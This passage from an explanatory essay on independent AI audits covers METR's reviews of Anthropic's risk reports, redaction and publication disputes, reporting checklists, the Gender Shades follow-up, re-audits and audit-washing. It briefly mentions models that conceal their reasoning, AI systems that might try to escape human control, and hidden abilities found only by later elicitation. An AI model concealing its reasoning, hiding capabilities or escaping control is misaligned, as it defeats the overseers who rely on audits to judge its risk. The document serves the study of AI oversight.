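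Exchanging drafts can also improve the auditee's work. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR disclosed both sets of counts. If it had given only the second, readers would have thought Anthropic's original argument was sounder than it was. For the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions.

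### What a report must contain

Two published guides cover most of what an outsider needs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal industry department (ISED), gives broader guidance for evaluators of any AI system.

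| Item | STREAM | Canadian guidance | Example from the welfare audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The threat, and the exact model version | Purpose, context of use, version and settings | The version used from March to June, but not caseworkers' later decisions |
| Access received | Which safeguards were active | Not listed | All logs and cut-off settings |
| Access refused | Not listed | Not listed | Source code, because of the developer's contract |
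| Methods | Number of test items, an example, and how graders scored it | Measures, data, procedure and the reasons for choosing them | 500 claimants drawn from the city's register |
| Limits | Uncertainty, disagreements, and what would disprove the conclusion | Confidence intervals and sources of error | Too few claimants over 65 to judge |
| Funding and ties | Not listed | The evaluator's relationship with the developer or deployer | The council paid a fixed fee |

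Neither guide calls for a list of the access an auditor was refused. STREAM is mainly for companies that report their own tests, which probably explains why it omits this list and doesn't cover funding. An outside auditor should report both the refusals and the audit's funding.

STREAM is most demanding about interpretation. It asks companies to report which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and how much time they allowed before release to interpret the results. If a company allowed only one day, a reader may reasonably doubt that a bad result could have stopped the launch.

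The Canadian guidance shows why a score needs a confidence interval. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

Some details are too dangerous to publish. The Canadian guidance sets out what the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer should each receive. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing its statement in the report. Their standard assesses only how well a company reports a test, so a company could satisfy every item by fully describing a weak test.

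### Judging a redaction

In its 2025 review, METR considered how much text Anthropic wanted to remove, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR accepted the cuts but recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the missing information about how its models differed, and Anthropic did.

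A company can avoid these tests by leaving evidence out of its report. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research contained no redactions for METR to comment on, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence that it only summarised, and METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out. An auditor's contract should therefore let her comment on omissions as well as redactions.

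Anthropic has also had one of its own models check a draft risk report against internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review took 24 minutes and produced three criticisms, which Anthropic published. One was that the company had entirely redacted one of the incidents most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a less specific account. Readers could therefore learn that something important was missing, but this was a first-party check by the product under review, so it can't replace a check by an outsider.

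### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

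The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having company employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The fear is reasonable, but an engineer will speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is watching. Another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

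OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. That is compatible with editorial independence if the details are in fact secret. Anthropic replied that its established evaluators choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. But it said it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. That right contradicts Amodei's promise and affects the evaluators least able to resist. A right to comment on drafts would be enough to correct a new evaluator's misunderstandings.

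Accounts of the contracts conflict. Stan writes that a contract seen by Reuters lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, while Radar Digital reports that some contracts forbid this.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Сизов (2026) quotes them in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto publication and can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut is justified.

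The next major report showed how much a company can remove from a report even without a veto. On 5 November METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

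METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also wrote that Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information, a much broader right than Anthropic had described three weeks earlier. METR began its work in August, so older terms may have applied.

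The missing evidence matters because, according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what a public version can lose. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version put the central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a speed-up of more than two was plausible. The public sentence was defensible, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

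Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. The company refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted on Anthropic's behalf that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that commercially sensitive material might need to stay unpublished, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

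Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic's stated reason is that rivals could use the information, and the committee isn't a rival. The committee could ask specialists at Britain's AI Security Institute, with which Anthropic already works, to read the report on its behalf, since politicians do leak documents and few of them could interpret training data.

### Which publication rule works best

| Rule | What the public gets | What the regulator gets | Main weakness |
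|---|---|---|---|
| Full report to the regulator, redacted version for the public (EU platform audits) | Most of the report | Everything | The regulator may not read it |
| Auditor publishes, auditee cuts listed secrets (Anthropic's October terms) | Most of the report | Nothing more by right | The company may stretch the list |
| Summary only (New York hiring audits) | A few numbers | Nothing more unless it asks | Nobody can see poor methods or gaps |
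| Publication with the auditee's consent | Whatever the auditee likes | Nothing by right | Bad reports disappear |

Requiring the auditee's consent to publish does the most damage, because it distorts the whole public record even if every published report is accurate. Suppose 40 of 100 audits find serious faults. If the auditees allow 55 of the 60 good reports and 5 of the 40 bad ones to be published, only 8% of published audits will show a serious fault, although the true figure is 40%.

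Publishing only a summary of an audit is better than publishing nothing if a regulator can demand the rest. For its early 2026 report on AI agents inside four companies, METR let the companies approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but gave them no editorial control. This arrangement protects the auditor's conclusion but doesn't give readers the evidence behind it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that a trusted evaluator's verdict isn't enough for frontier AI. Companies rarely make standard claims that an auditor can verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can give a short opinion because readers know the rules she applied, but an AI evaluator who gives only her conclusion asks readers to trust her judgement on questions that experts still dispute.

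Publishing everything would also carry risks, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help less careful developers. The best of the four rules is to give the regulator the full report and the public a redacted one. Illinois weakens it by giving even its own officials a redacted copy. The auditor should also be free to describe each important redaction and say whether it affected her conclusion.

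### Does publication change behaviour?

The classic evidence comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how often face-analysis programs from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++, misclassified people as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, and the researchers named the companies.

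For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018 on the companies' updated products and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
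| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The named companies improved most on the group that the audit had publicised, which is good evidence that the audit influenced them. But the auditors didn't pick these companies at random, and there are no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so the table can't show how much the named companies would have improved without the publicity. They also knew which test they had failed, and could have improved on it without improving as much elsewhere.

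Most audits have no such result. In *AI Auditing* (2024), Abeba Birhane, Raji and three co-authors surveyed audits by academics, journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultants, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. They attributed the difference to each audit's design and institutional setting as well as its technical method. An academic can measure a disparity well but publish it where no regulator, customer or affected person will read it. A journalist or campaign group is more likely to start with the people harmed and to keep pressing for a remedy after publication.

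Newer evidence from frontier AI is discouraging. The Belfer Center's reviewers found a specific and proportionate public response to only 25 of 179 significant findings. The face-analysis audits had advantages that most of these findings lack. They gave each company one simple number to compare with its competitors', the companies knew how to improve it, and customers could buy from someone else. A finding that a model sometimes conceals its reasoning gives customers much less to compare.

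Public failures may influence companies more than published audits do. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a wave of incidents in 2026, though it is unclear how much the publicity contributed, since the companies had their own reasons to worry. Publishing an audit can still lead a forum to ask questions it would not otherwise have known to ask. Byrne, for example, requested the missing evidence because METR had published its conclusions and disclosed the redactions.

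### Response, correction and re-audit

The city's response should accept or reject each finding, with reasons. For each one it accepts, it should name a responsible official and a deadline. The EU's rules for platforms require much the same. The council should decide beforehand what happens if the city misses a deadline. For example, it could suspend the program or withhold payment from the developer.

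Besides fixing the program, the city has to reopen the cases of people it wrongly investigated, repay them where necessary and tell them what happened. An auditor who retests only the new version could report success while last year's claimants are still owed money.

The auditor should retest with new claims, because the developer may have tuned the program to the old ones, and she needs enough of them to tell whether the disparity is gone. Suppose the old version flagged immigrants' claims twice as often as other people's. She runs the new version on 200 claims from each group, and it flags 12 from immigrants and 10 from others. The ratio is now 1.2, and the city announces that the difference is no longer statistically significant. But with so few flagged claims, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.7, so the original disparity might still be there. If she samples 5,000 claims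 from each group and the program flags 300 and 250, the range narrows to between 1.02 and 1.41. In that case, the city has fixed most of the problem but probably not all of it.

### When a conclusion expires

A change can invalidate some of an audit's findings without voiding the whole audit. Brundage and colleagues propose two ways to tell when a finding has lapsed. Auditors would state the assumptions each finding depends on. They would also combine periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as governance, with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents and automated monitoring of settings that change daily.

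| Change | Conclusion that should lapse | Conclusion that can stand |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model | How the system behaves | Whether the company ran its earlier tests |
| The city changes the cut-off score | How often it flags each group | Whether a claimant's name affects the score |
| New kinds of people apply for welfare | How often it flags each group | Whether a claimant's name affects the score |
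| A chatbot gains access to email or company servers | Whether the product is safe to use | What the model knows |
| The company loosens its safety filters | How often the product refuses dangerous requests | What the model can do without filters |
| Researchers find a better way to draw out hidden abilities | What the model can't do | Dangerous abilities already found |
| A serious incident occurs | Whether the relevant controls work | Findings about unrelated controls |

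A conclusion about what a model can't do may become outdated even if the company has changed nothing, because outsiders have learned how to get more out of the same model. A fixed date alone is therefore a poor way to decide when a conclusion expires, though setting a latest date helps catch changes that nobody reported.

An auditor can also state in advance which new versions a conclusion covers. Anthropic's 2025 risk report applied to Claude Opus 4 and to later models within a defined scope, and METR agreed that Opus 4.1 fell within it. This avoids repeating an audit for every small update, as long as someone outside the company confirms that the update is small.

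Reporting findings quickly is a harder problem. On 5 November, METR published its conclusion about Anthropic's models as of 15 July, almost four months earlier. By METR's estimate, the company was then improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, so readers learned mostly about the past. Auditors could issue short, dated updates while the full report is being redacted.

Companies can dismiss bad findings by saying that the audit tested an outdated version of their product. Amazon made this objection when *Actionable Auditing* appeared. The objection may be correct in a given case, but a company that updates its product every month could raise it against every audit. An unfavourable finding should therefore stand until a retest shows that the fault has gone, though a favourable one should lapse when the system changes in a relevant way.

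### The charge of audit-washing

*Audit-washing* means using a weak audit to make a system or company look more trustworthy than the evidence warrants. This can happen even with an honest, careful auditor, if the company restricts her to a question unlikely to expose problems and then advertises that it has passed an independent audit.

Auditors can resist this by rejecting credit they haven't earned. After early work with OpenAI and Anthropic, METR wrote that nobody should think it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, with too little access and no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally expected its results to affect a release.

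Gyges (2026) criticises METR's newer role inside Anthropic in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. He argues that METR has close social ties to AI companies' staff and too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR itself discloses the social ties and that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees. Two and a half full-time people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size.

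But METR has published conclusions that a company buying a favourable verdict would not want. For example, its May 2026 review found too little support for the conclusion of an Anthropic risk report. The November finding of rapid progress is weaker evidence of independence, because Anthropic broadly agreed with it and investors may even like it. METR has also agreed in every one of these reviews that the catastrophic risk was low, though that may be because the risk was in fact low.

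Gyges is right that METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, but auditors normally lack that power. They report their findings, and a forum has to act on them. Anthropic's refusal to show the evidence to a parliamentary committee is therefore a more serious weakness than METR's lack of power. So far the arrangement has produced real criticism, but outsiders can't fully check it.

To refute the charge in a particular case, an auditee has to show that the audit could have hurt it. The city could point to criteria that the council set before the tests and a contract that let the auditor publish a bad result without its consent. It could also show that its announcements claimed no more than she concluded, and that it made a costly change because of something she found.

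That last kind of evidence won't exist if the program was fair from the start, because an honest audit may then find nothing to change. The council can instead test the auditor's method. A second team could prepare ten copies of the program, hide a known bias in five, and ask her to find the biased ones without telling her how many there are. If she finds most of them and doesn't flag the fair copies as biased, her clean report on the real program deserves some trust. If she misses most of them, the report is weak evidence of fairness, however independent she is.
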